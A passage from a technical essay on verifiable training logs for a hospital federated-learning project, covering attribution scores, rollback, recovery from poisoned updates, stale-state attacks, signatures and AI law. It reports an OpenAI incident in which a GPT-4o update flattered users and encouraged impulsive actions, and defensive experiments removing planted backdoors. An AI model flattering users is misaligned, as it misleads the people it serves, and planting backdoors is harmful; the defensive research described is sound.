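| Photographs | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
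| Brain scans, 871 people | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| Brain scans, 582 people | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.5 GB |

The photograph logs take up about 200 bytes per picture per pass. At that rate, logging 120,000 X-rays over 200 rounds would take 4.8 GB, compared with under 4 MB for the hospitals' own log.

The contribution scores need more caution than the records of use. For a training sample $s$ and a prediction on another sample $s'$, the score is

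$$I(s \to s') = \sum_{c} \nabla \ell(\theta_c, s') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_c, s)$$

Here $\theta_c$ denotes the weights at checkpoint $c$ and $\ell$ is the model's error. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction of weight change that increases that error fastest. If the gradients for the two samples point the same way, a training step that reduces the error on $s$ also reduces it on $s'$, and the score is positive. FG-Trac uses only three checkpoints and only the last layer of the network, which saves time but leaves out most of the training.

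In one test, a photograph of a deer had scores of about 9 to 12 for other deer and about −1.6 for frogs, cats and horses. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are meaningful. But the formula gives a score for any picture, even one the model never trained on, and two deer would probably produce similar values in the last layer anyway. The Merkle proof shows only that nobody has changed the score since FG-Trac recorded it.

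Scores of this type also depend on chance. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a model on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two images of one class. The same image scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later. This matters less to an auditor investigating one particular run than to Hospital C if it plans to delete the highest-scoring scans and train again. Retraining on even the same dataset can produce a different model, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out.

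In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such scores against known causes. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern or fact from a language model's training data and trained again to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether three scoring methods, one similar to FG-Trac's, picked out the same sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also warn that methods which estimate the effect of removing one example can miss the effect of a group. For example, if 500 scans from the new scanner have the wrong label, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

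FG-Trac doesn't deal with operators who suppress entries before the root reaches the blockchain, and Chen and colleagues leave federated learning to future work. Hospital C would have to run FG-Trac on its own machines, so it could leave out the scans it wanted to hide. If the hospital cooperates, the auditor can use the scores to choose suspicious scans and then test them as a group. Hospital C would repeat its 600 steps for round 120 several times with those scans and several times without them, using different random seeds. A difference between the two sets of runs that is larger than the variation between seeds would be much better evidence than the scores.

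## Returning to an earlier model

Once the auditor has traced the fault to round 120, the hospitals will want to go back to the model of round 119. They cannot recover it from the log, because a 32-byte digest can confirm that a file is the right one but cannot be used to rebuild 100 million weights. In Balla and Lalis's system, for example, the blockchain holds only the models' identifiers, and the models are kept in a separate store that Balla and Lalis assume is reliable. If that store loses a file, the blockchain can show only which file is missing.

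### How much to store

The 200 combined models take up 80 GB, and the 1,600 hospital updates another 640 GB. A rollback needs only the combined models. Every hospital downloads these anyway, so if each one keeps what it receives, there will be a copy at each of the eight sites. The hospital updates are useful for tracing faults and for some methods of repairing a model.

If the hospitals keep only every tenth combined model, storage falls from 80 GB to 8 GB. The latest good model they have stored would then be from round 110, so they would lose nine good rounds of training.

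They could also store the first model whole and, for each later one, only its difference from the model before. Successive models are close to each other, but this saves limited space because training changes most weights slightly, and the last binary digits of those changes look random, so no program can compress them much. Srinivasan Ashok (2026), in *ULPack*, tested exact compression on eight families of language models. The compressed differences took up 71 to 79 percent of the full size for four-byte weights and 47 to 68 percent for two-byte weights, except in one two-byte run of reinforcement learning that barely changed the weights, where they took up less than 5 percent.

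| What the hospitals keep | Size | What they can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Digests only | 57.6 kB | Nothing |
| Every tenth combined model | 8 GB | 20 models |
| Exact differences between combined models | 57–63 GB | All 200 models, unless a file in the sequence is damaged |
| Every combined model | 80 GB | All 200 models |
| Every combined model and hospital update | 720 GB | All 200 models and every hospital's contribution |

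The third row assumes that the hospitals' model compresses about as well as a language model. To restore round 119 from differences, the hospitals would have to apply 118 of them in order, and one damaged file would make every later model unrecoverable. Saving about 20 GB is hardly worth that risk. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, 200 full copies would take 400 TB, and storing differences instead could save well over 100 TB. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (2026), a plan for shared research infrastructure, calls for a checkpoint in every round but leaves open whether to store full models, differences or compressed updates.

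Inexact differences can be much smaller than exact ones. The method in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) stores a fine-tuned model in less than a fifth of the space of a full copy at two bytes per weight. But the restored weights differ slightly from the originals, so their digest no longer matches, and the hospitals could not prove they had returned to the round 119 model.

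Old copies also carry a privacy risk. *TRACE* (2026) points out that if the hospitals retrain the model to remove a patient's data, engineers or auditors who can open the versions from before and after the removal can compare them, which may expose the removed information. Restoring the earlier version would also bring back the influence of those data. The hospitals should therefore restrict access to old models and, before restoring one, check which removals have taken place since it was made.

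### The rollback procedure

The hospitals first agree on which model to return to. The round 119 model passed the auditor's scanner test, but it also has to pass the hospitals' ordinary tests. Someone then fetches it from a backup, along with that round's X-ray scaling rules, and checks the whole manifest against the root digest in entry 1,071.

Six signatures is a reasonable requirement for a rollback too. If all eight hospitals had to sign, Hospital C could block the withdrawal of a model that its own update had spoiled. If only two had to sign, they could undo months of the others' work. A single hospital should still be free to immediately stop using the model on its own patients.

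The server company then appends a new record to the log:

```
kind:             rollback, version 1
target:           sha256 2d6b...91fa   (combined model, round 119)
withdrawn:        sha256 8c30...4be2   (combined model, round 200)
reason:           misses pneumonia on portable scanners
tests of target
  portable:       170 found of 200
  fixed:          174 found of 200
tests of withdrawn model
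  portable:       142 found of 200
  fixed:          178 found of 200
signatures:       hospitals a, b, d, e, g, h
---
received:         2026-11-16T09:30:00Z
previous entry:   sha256 b7e4...20cd
log signature:    server company
```

This entry, number 1,801, points to the old weights and deletes nothing. The faulty branch stays visible, so a patient who had an X-ray in the meantime can still find out which model read it. The "withdrawn" line limits the order to one model. Without it, someone could reuse the signed order later to undo a good model.

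When training resumes, the hospitals' new updates list the round 119 model as their parent. The lineage forks there, with one branch leading to the withdrawn model and the other to its replacement. The hospitals should number the next round 201, because a second round 120 would confuse readers of the log.

Software that installs updates may reject older versions. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, does this to stop attackers from making a computer install software older than the version it had already recorded as available. The hospitals' computers should therefore compare log entry numbers rather than training round numbers, because entry 1,801 is newer than entry 1,800 even though it points to older weights.

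### Why leaving out one hospital is not enough

Going back to round 119 discards 81 rounds of training and 648 hospital updates, 567 of them from the seven hospitals other than Hospital C. Averaging those 567 again without Hospital C's updates would not fully remove the fault's effects, because the other hospitals computed their later updates from a model that already contained the fault.

Suppose again that all eight hospitals have equal shares, and consider a single weight. After round 119 it is 1.0, which is also the best value for the data of every hospital except Hospital C. In each round, these seven hospitals move the weight halfway towards 1.0. In round 120 they leave it unchanged, but Hospital C lowers it by 3.2. The average change is −0.4, so the weight falls to 0.6. In round 121 each of the seven raises it by 0.2, to 0.8.

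Without Hospital C, the weight would have stayed at 1.0. If the hospitals average the seven stored files from round 121, they get 0.8, which still contains part of the fault. If they add the seven stored changes to a clean model instead, they get 1.2, because those changes correct an error that the clean model never had.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, tried the second approach, applying only the honest clients' stored updates to a fresh model. The result did little better than random guessing. They therefore adjusted each stored update for the difference between the old model and the recovered one. In simplified form,

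$$\hat{u} = u + s\,(\hat{w} - w)$$

Here $u$ is the stored change, $w$ is the weight it started from, $\hat{w}$ is the weight in the recovered model, and $s$ is how fast a hospital's change varies with the starting weight. In the example, $s$ is −0.5, so the adjusted change in round 121 is 0.2 − 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 0, which is correct. With 100 million weights, $s$ becomes a table of $10^{16}$ numbers. FedRecover estimates the effect of this table, without computing the table itself, from a few recent rounds in which the clients computed their updates afresh.

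### Recovering a model from stored updates

These estimates drift, so FedRecover collects real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In one test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer, and it worked every time. After either FedRecover or complete retraining, the backdoor worked 1 percent of the time and the model misread 7 percent of ordinary test images. FedRecover required 88 percent less work from the clients than retraining, but the server had to store up to 200 GB.

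Cao and colleagues start again from the initial model because their server does not know when the attack began. The hospitals know this, so they could start from round 119. With the same settings, they would need real updates in about 30 of the 81 rounds. The estimates for the other rounds might not be good enough, because clients in the main experiments took one training step per round, whereas a hospital with 30,000 images takes 600. The mathematical guarantee also rests on assumptions that may not hold for neural networks.

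Later methods store less. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, which keeps the 60 percent of rounds that changed the model most and the updates from the 70 percent of clients that contributed most to each of those rounds. For the hospitals, this would reduce 640 GB of updates to about 270 GB. To recover from an attack, Crab returns to the latest stored model that the attackers had not affected much. When half of the clients attacked a model for reading handwritten digits, its accuracy fell to 46.69 percent. Crab raised it to 88.11 percent, compared with 93.28 percent after retraining. However, some of the updates an auditor would need to test each hospital's effect in a round would be missing.

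Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, describe FAUN, a method that needs only the attackers' last ten updates and a small set of clean data. It estimates the direction in which the attackers were pushing the model, subtracts it over ten rounds and then lets the honest clients continue training. They compared it with the other methods, including the older FedEraser, after 6 of 20 clients had tried to ruin a digit-reading model. FedEraser stores updates at fixed intervals and has the clients retrain briefly to correct the direction of those updates.

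| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete retraining | 97.8% | 406 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 124 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 376 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 s |

FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining. This does not contradict Cao and colleagues, who counted the clients' work but not the time the server spends on its estimates. FedRecover therefore suits phones better than hospitals, which have more powerful computers. FAUN is faster, but it assumes that the attackers keep pushing the model in the same direction. If Hospital C had corrected its labels by round 150, its last ten updates would contain no information about the fault.

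*Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) describes the newest method, which accounts for when each client contributed, because some periods of training shape the model more than others. The server stores only a short summary of each client's updates. To remove a client, it retrains with the remaining clients whose updates agreed with the shared model but had little in common with the removed client's. With 25 of 64 clients, this took about 69 percent less communication than complete retraining. On a set of small photographs spread unevenly among the clients, one version of the method reached 57.10 percent accuracy, compared with 55.28 percent for complete retraining and 9.68 percent for FedEraser. The photographs showed ten kinds of object, so FedEraser did no better than guessing, although it had done well on digits in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The hospitals'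 data are also uneven, so good results on evenly spread data are only weak evidence that a method would work for them.

For eight hospitals, I would expect ordinary retraining from round 119 to be the best choice.

It repeats about 40 percent of the original work, uses no estimates, and lets Hospital C rejoin once it has corrected its labels. Whichever method the hospitals choose, they need a test that would expose a failed repair. *HermesHFL* (2026) describes an experiment in which one worker's training examples contained a planted backdoor. The backdoor worked about 90 percent of the time before the system removed that worker and almost never afterwards. When the system did not carry out the removal request, the backdoor eventually worked every time. The hospitals can use the auditor's scanner test to check their own repair in the same way.

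### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A rollback also depends on somebody noticing the problem and having the authority to act. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and could see the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

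OpenAI still had the old weights, but it had no test for this fault. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. Before round 1, the hospitals could agree on which test results trigger a rollback, who can order one outside working hours, and what to do until it is complete. In the portable-scanner case, radiologists could read those X-rays without the model for a few days.

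The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Returning to the previous version removed all of them, so OpenAI did not have to identify the cause first. The hospitals can likewise return to an earlier model before the auditor finishes.

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems, so it could change the model for everyone. The hospitals cannot, because entry 1,801 will not remove a round 200 model that a clinic has downloaded or a quantised copy that someone has installed beside an X-ray machine. The lineage shows which derived models have records, so the hospitals can warn the organisations responsible for them, but unrecorded copies will stay in use until somebody notices.

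### Old states presented as current

In a stale-state attack, someone passes off an old state as the current one. Security papers often call this a rollback attack, although it is nearly the opposite of the hospitals' rollback, which everyone can see in the log. Digests and signatures alone do not prevent it, because the old state was genuine when its author signed it. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, have the same weakness. They can encrypt and authenticate a file before storing it on an ordinary disk, but *Chimera* (2026) explains that this protects the file's integrity without showing that it is the latest version.

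*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that trains a model on sensitive data inside a trusted execution environment and adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. Each computation uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. The program saves the remaining budget in an encrypted file on a disk that the server's operator controls. A dishonest operator could let the program use up the budget, then restore the old file and request the same computation again with new noise. Averaging 100 such results would reduce the noise to a tenth.

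MammothDP prevents this with a hash chain of everything the program has received:

$$c_t = H(c_{t-1},\ x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest input. The program keeps the current value of the chain in its encrypted file and also in protected storage, such as the memory of a security chip, which the operator cannot set back. For each new input, it works as follows:

1. It opens the file and checks that the chain value inside matches the one in protected storage. An old file contains an old value, so the program rejects it.
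2. It adds the new input to the chain and writes the new value to protected storage.
3. It does the computation and deducts the cost from the budget.
4. It saves the new model, budget and chain value in a new encrypted file.

If the machine crashes during the third step, protected storage already contains $c_t$ but the file still contains $c_{t-1}$. The program then accepts the file only together with the input it was working on, because only that input turns $c_{t-1}$ into $c_t$. It also reuses the same random numbers, so the operator cannot get fresh noise by crashing the machine repeatedly.

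The hash chain comes from an earlier system called Memoir. Another predecessor, ElephantDP, used a counter and updated protected storage only after the computation. An operator could therefore start a computation, time it and stop it before it saved anything, and repeat this without limit. The running times can reveal information about the data. MammothDP prevents this unlimited repetition by writing to protected storage before the computation starts.

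According to *CVM-Store* (2026), trusted execution environments that protect whole virtual machines lack a counter that only goes up, so they need an outside service to confirm which state is the latest. CVM-Store contacts that service only at intervals, so the host can still undo anything that happened since the last confirmation. *DIST-FL* (2026) applies the idea to federated learning. Several servers record each round's random seeds, combined results and model in a shared append-only ledger, and a server that restarts can fetch the agreed state from there.

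The hospitals can protect their X-ray computers more simply by storing the latest head and entry count in each computer's security chip. If someone sends a computer the withdrawn model with a log of 1,800 entries, the computer rejects it because it has already received entry 1,801. A computer that has been offline since before the rollback has not received that entry, and an attacker who controls its connection can keep it out of date by repeatedly sending files it already has. The Update Framework calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The two-day limit on witness signatures also protects against this, but a long network failure would then stop the model even without an attack, and the radiologists would have to read the X-rays without it.

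## Using the record to hold parties responsible

Once the hospitals return to the round 119 model, someone has to take responsibility for the missed pneumonia and pay for repeating 81 rounds of training. The auditor has shown that Hospital C's update in round 120 caused the fault. Suppose a radiologist then rereads some images from Hospital C's new portable scanner and finds many that show pneumonia but are labelled "clear". Hospital C's record for the round, entry 1,074, includes the line "two radiologists read every new scan", which the members had agreed to add for new equipment. Hospital C now has to explain that line, and it may begin by denying that it wrote it.

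### What the signature proves

Hospital C's signature shows that somebody used its secret key to sign exactly this text, including the line about the radiologists and the root digest of the weights. Whoever has the key could sign a record today and date it last May, so the date must come from the log, for example from a head covering entry 1,074 that a newspaper printed on 15 May. A signed record therefore proves that a given key had signed a given statement about a given model by the time a given head was published.

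It does not prove that Hospital C's managers knew about the statement, that the statement is true, or that the update did any harm. The auditor had to establish the harm separately by leaving out each hospital in turn. Linking the key to a responsible organisation requires several arrangements, which the members should make before round 1.

### From the key to the organisation

Holding a hospital responsible for a signed entry first requires knowing who could have used its key. If the server company installed Hospital C's software and manages the hospital's key, the company could have signed entry 1,074 itself, and the signature doesn't show which of the two did. Each hospital should therefore create its own key and keep it in a device that signs records but never releases the key.

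Another option is to sign without a lasting key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how this works in Sigstore. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and a public log stores the signature. A thief then has to take over the account instead of stealing a key. CoSAI presents short-lived certificates as an answer to leaked keys and gives the SolarWinds attack as an example of a leak. It is a poor example because, as far as is publicly known, the attackers inserted their code before SolarWinds built and signed its software. The company then signed the malicious version with its own valid certificate, which short-lived certificates would not have prevented.

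Hospital C could also deny that the person who signed had the authority to do so, saying that "c-release-2" was a junior employee who should never have approved an update. To prevent this, a senior officer of each hospital signs a log entry listing which keys may sign which kinds of record, and until when. The other members may rely on that list until a later entry changes it.

Hospital C may also say that a thief used its key. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* points out that a signature alone gives the owner no way to notice this, because the thief can send a malicious update to one chosen victim. A log lets the owner see the misuse. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of PhoneCo, a fictional phone maker whose phones install an update only if they find it in a public log. PhoneCo's security team compares every entry with its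 own list of releases. If the team sees a digest it doesn't recognise, it treats the key as stolen and replaces it.

Hospital C can check the log in the same way, since only a few entries per round are in its name. The contract could give each hospital three days to dispute an entry and treat silence as acceptance. A hospital that discovers its key has been stolen adds an entry cancelling the key, and the others reject anything signed with it afterwards. The cancellation should not apply to entries more than three days old, because otherwise a hospital could disown an old record it regretted by reporting a theft. Hospital C left entry 1,074 undisputed from May to November, so under this rule it is responsible for that entry.

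The contract must specify who is responsible for what. Each hospital could be responsible for its files and its description of the data, and the server company for the averaging. Responsibility for the release could fall to the organisations whose approvers signed it. The contract should also separate false statements from honest mistakes. If two radiologists did read every scan, as Hospital C recorded, but both made mistakes, the hospital submitted a bad update with a true record. The members may want to share the cost of such mistakes, but not the cost of a false record. The contract doesn't bind the patient, who isn't a party to it and can sue whichever hospital the law allows.

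If a signed model fails, the signature can help its producer show that somebody else altered the model after release. If nobody altered it, the signature makes it harder for the producer to deny that the faulty model is its own. CoSAI therefore greatly exaggerates when it writes that signing makes model producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures".

### Every entry as a claim

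CoSAI recommends treating each signed statement as a claim by a named party, an approach it calls the claimant model. People who want to use a machine learning model first decide whose claims they trust, then check the signatures. If a claim turns out to be false, they can reduce their trust in the party that made it. Users set their own policies, so the scheme needs no central authority to certify that claims are true.

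The idea comes from work on transparency logs. Trillian is an open-source program for running such logs, and its documentation includes the *Claimant Model*, which defines the roles. A claimant makes a claim, and a believer acts on it in a way it would not if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true and reports false claims to an arbiter, who can act on them. In the hospitals' case, Hospital C is the claimant in entry 1,074, and the other hospitals are believers because they let its update into the average.

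Trillian's documentation also requires that claims be falsifiable. "Staff checked the labels carefully" would fail this test, since almost any evidence is compatible with it. "Two radiologists read every new scan" passes, because one scan with a single reader would refute it. If a claim has several parts, every part needs a verifier:

| Part of Hospital C's claim | Who can verify it |
|---|---|
| The weights have this digest | Anyone with the files |
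| The model found this many pneumonia cases | Anyone with the files and the test set |
| The set contains 30,000 images | Hospital C, or an auditor it admits |
| Two radiologists read every new scan | Hospital C, or an auditor it admits |

A believer often can't check a claim and relies on trust in the claimant, as Trillian's introduction to the Claimant Model acknowledges. Users can learn from a valid signature only whom to blame if the information in a statement is wrong. CoSAI overlooks this when it says that a valid signature lets users believe the information.

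### When losing trust is a deterrent

The threat of losing trust works only if somebody can discover the falsehood and the party has something to lose. Trillian's example of certificate authorities, companies that vouch for the identity of websites, meets both conditions. If an authority issues a certificate for a website without the owner's permission, the owner can find it in a public log of certificates and recognise it as false. The owner also has good reason to complain. Browser makers can then stop accepting that authority's certificates, which would ruin its business.

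Sigsum's *Claimant model* describes a case where the first condition is weaker. In its basic version, a publisher claims that a file has a certain digest and that nobody else produced it. Only the publisher can verify this, and no official body deals with false claims, so the only penalty is damage to the publisher's reputation. This gives reasonable protection against a stolen key, because an honest publisher wants to discover the theft, but none against a publisher that lies, because nobody else can verify the claim. The last two parts of Hospital C's claim have the same weakness unless an auditor can gain access to the hospital.

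A rough calculation shows how much the chance of discovery matters. A party that cares only about money gains from a false claim if

$$g > p\,L$$

where $g$ is what it saves by lying, $p$ is the probability that someone finds out, and $L$ is what it then loses. Suppose a second reading of 3,000 new scans costs €30,000. If the auditor visits one hospital in eight each year and would notice the missing readings half the time, $p$ is 1/16, and the loss has to exceed €480,000 to make lying unprofitable. If no outsider can ever see the scans, $p$ is close to zero and no realistic penalty is enough.

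Whether Hospital C has that much to lose depends on its position. A hospital has a reputation and a licence to protect, but a small data supplier might close down and rejoin under a new name. A party excluded for dishonesty also loses less towards the end of a project, when few rounds remain. Requiring a deposit from each party before round 1 would help with both problems. A party may also be too valuable to exclude. Hospital C contributes a quarter of the images, so the others would harm their own model by expelling it.

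They can instead reduce their trust gradually. Trillian's documentation distinguishes "trust but verify", where the believer acts on a claim at once and somebody checks it later, from "verify before use". After a false record, the server could hold back Hospital C's updates until an auditor has checked them, while the other seven hospitals continue as before. Members should face a smaller penalty for mistakes they report themselves than for mistakes that others find. Otherwise, a hospital that finds wrong labels in its data has a reason to keep quiet.

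### Approvals, waivers and refusals

Technical entries record what happened to a model, but not who decided it should happen. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical bank. A risk committee approves a base language model and the training data, and the bank then fine-tunes the model to answer mortgage questions and releases it to some customers. Months later, a customer follows the model's advice and then learns that the mortgage it recommended doesn't suit their income. Like the health system with its visit notes, the bank has to find out which version was live and who had approved it. It also has to find out whether anyone had authorised an emergency change.

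The log that Ojewale and colleagues propose therefore has three kinds of entry for human decisions. An approval permits something, such as a wider release. A waiver allows a departure from the normal rules under stated limits, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that the bank has a licence for its data. Each entry gives the person responsible, the reasons, the model and uses it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

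In the hospitals' project, the server company released the round 120 model despite its poor test result. From the test result and the release alone, an investigator can't tell whether nobody read the result, somebody read it and accepted the risk, or somebody objected and was overruled. With a waiver, the log would answer this:

```
kind:             waiver, version 1
model:            sha256 e90f...73b8   (combined model, round 120)
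rule:             at least 880 of 1000 pneumonia cases found
result:           840 of 1000
reason:           expected to recover within five rounds
condition:        a radiologist reads every X-ray marked "clear"
expires:          end of round 125
requested by:     server-ops-1
granted by:       server-release-1
```

This waiver would weaken the company's position in one way, because it proves the company knew about the drop. But it also shows the company set a condition. If Hospital A's radiologists didn't read the "clear" X-rays, part of the responsibility moves to Hospital A, provided somebody told it about the condition. If the model was still in use in round 126 without a new waiver, the company broke its own limit.

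Ojewale and colleagues define no log entry for refusals, and the hospitals should add one. Suppose the company asks three of its managers to release the round 120 model, and two refuse and one agrees. A log with only approvals would show one request and one approval. The hospitals can prevent this omission by logging each request before anyone decides on it, and requiring it to end in an approval, a refusal or a withdrawal. A manager who refuses would also have proof of the refusal.

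People can still leave decisions out of the log. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), Mushkani proposes a ledger of what residents contribute to public AI systems and what changes as a result, and names selective omission as a primary risk. One remedy is to block the next step until the required entry is in the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk uses could require an approval before any release. The hospitals' computers could enforce this by loading only models that have an approval in the log. People would then probably approve some models without reading the test results, but the log would at least show who approved them.

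### Who may ask, and what follows

A complete log is of little use if nobody has to answer questions about it. Ojewale and colleagues write that accountability also requires identifiable actors, a way to question them (such as an internal review, a regulator or a court), and possible consequences. Mushkani writes that the proposed ledger "does not guarantee accountability" unless institutions add audit rights and enforcement. Google TrustFabric notes that if nobody acts when a verifier finds a malicious entry, PhoneCo's phones will install the update anyway.

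The hospitals' contract should therefore say who may demand access to the scans, reading lists and staff behind a record, and how quickly a member must provide it. The other members and the regulator will have such rights, but the patient may have to go to court to see even the entry for the model that read the X-ray. A patients' organisation that already acts as a witness for the log could request access on patients' behalf. Mushkani would go further and let community representatives pause a function until it passes agreed tests. This works only inside an organisation that has accepted it, and Mushkani's paper doesn't report a long-term trial.

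People who ask for an explanation also need records that link each contribution to the changes it led to. Mushkani examined public documents from four urban AI projects that involved residents. None of the projects fully documented which contribution had led to which change in the system, and one did not document this at all. These projects wanted to show residents' influence, so weaker documentation seems likely where the parties expect a dispute.

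Even with good records, deciding who is responsible takes judgement. Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another. The bank in their example would still have to interview its staff to understand why the customer received bad advice.

### What the law requires

Laws can supply some of the missing rights and consequences. The European Union regulates AI systems by use, and the three US states with the most relevant laws regulate the developers of the largest models:

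| Law | Applies from | Independent audit every year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes |

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to two dates, and gives late technical standards and late national arrangements as reasons for amending the Act. The earlier date applies to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and the later one to AI in products that already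 have their own EU safety rules. A pneumonia detector would probably fall into the second group, as a medical device.

Article 12 mainly covers how a system runs, not how its developer trained it. According to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training belongs in the technical documentation, which should describe the data and the training, testing and validation processes and be kept up to date. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

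Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide by the company BAUER GROUP. At one round a day, the hospitals' round 120 model dates from 11 May and the rollback from 16 November, just over six months later. A hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period could therefore have deleted its first logs of the faulty model before the rollback.

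The US laws show what legislators ask of developers who keep their own records, though they would not apply to the hospitals. The Illinois law covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the hospitals' training would take perhaps $10^{19}$. California's law relies on truthful public summaries and documents that the developer keeps, without a general audit, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The final version of New York's law dropped an annual audit but still requires safety plans, transparency reports and notice of incidents within 72 hours, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports.

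Illinois went further. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report, and keep the full version while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

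The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine is only 0.2 percent of that revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same amounts for New York, which had originally planned fines ten times as high.

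None of these record-keeping duties requires tamper-evident records. A text file that the provider can edit freely would satisfy the wording of Article 12, although the standards still in preparation could require more. The Illinois Act comes closest, because it requires the lead auditor to sign the report and developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. Neither rule would reveal that a developer had edited its own training records before the audit.

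A hash-chained log would suit the Illinois audits. Developers may require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to copy or remove documents, so an auditor who returns a year later might have nothing to compare the records with. The head of a log is only 64 characters long, so an auditor could write it down in 2028 and use it in 2029 to check that the developer was presenting the same history. But the Act also lets developers restrict note-taking, so the auditor should get permission to keep the head before accepting the job.

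## What a valid record cannot show when parties report their own metadata

Hospital C cannot deny that it signed the line "two radiologists read every new scan" in entry 1,074. But even if only one radiologist read them, every digest in the log would still match, because hashing and signing work the same way on a false sentence as on a true one.

### What a hash check compares

An auditor with a trusted head can conclude that someone with Hospital C's key made the statement about the radiologists by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. The statement could still be false, or Hospital C could have left out relevant information.

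To check entry $t$, the auditor computes $H(h_{t-1},\ r_t)$ and compares the result with $h_t$. This computation uses only the previous digest and the record, so the same record gives the same result whether one radiologist read the scans or two. Adding witnesses or having all eight hospitals run the ledger would not help, because these measures only protect the text that was recorded. *AuditWeave* explicitly assumes that people record events honestly, and does not claim to check whether the entries are true.

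The problem mainly affects self-reported metadata, where the party described is the only source. In Hospital C's record for round 57, these fields are the number of images, the data, the settings and the seed. Others can check the test results by repeating the test. They can only partly check the parents field, because the log shows that the round 56 model exists, but only Hospital C knows whether it started training from that model.

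### Five ways a valid record can mislead

| Failure | What Hospital C does | Does a hash check fail? |
|---|---|---|
| False value | Trains on 30,000 images and records 60,000 | Not until an auditor asks to see the images |
| Omitted dataset | Also trains on 5,000 scans that a nearby clinic never agreed to share | No |
| Unrecorded training run | Trains 20 times and records only the best run | No |
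| History written afterwards | Keeps no notes and invents them later | Only if someone outside already has a head that rules them out |
| Honest mistake | Copies the learning rate from a settings file that the program ignored | No |

Hospital C has a reason to exaggerate its number of images, because the server weights each update by that number. Claiming 60,000 images instead of 30,000 raises its share of the combined model from 25 to 40 percent. The other hospitals can check the server's arithmetic, but it will be correct for the false number. Hospital C must compute the digest of its image set from 60,000 scan digests, but it can make up half of them, since a salted digest looks like a random string. An auditor who asks for 20 scans at random would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the fraud. But Hospital C might claim that it erased the missing scans at the patients'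 request, since it also keeps the digests of erased scans. The members should therefore require it to log the number of erasures as they happen.

An omitted dataset is harder to discover. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers commit to their training data in a way that later lets them prove whether a given item is in the set. Hospital C trained on the clinic's 5,000 scans without listing them, so it could use this method to prove, correctly, that none of them is on its list.

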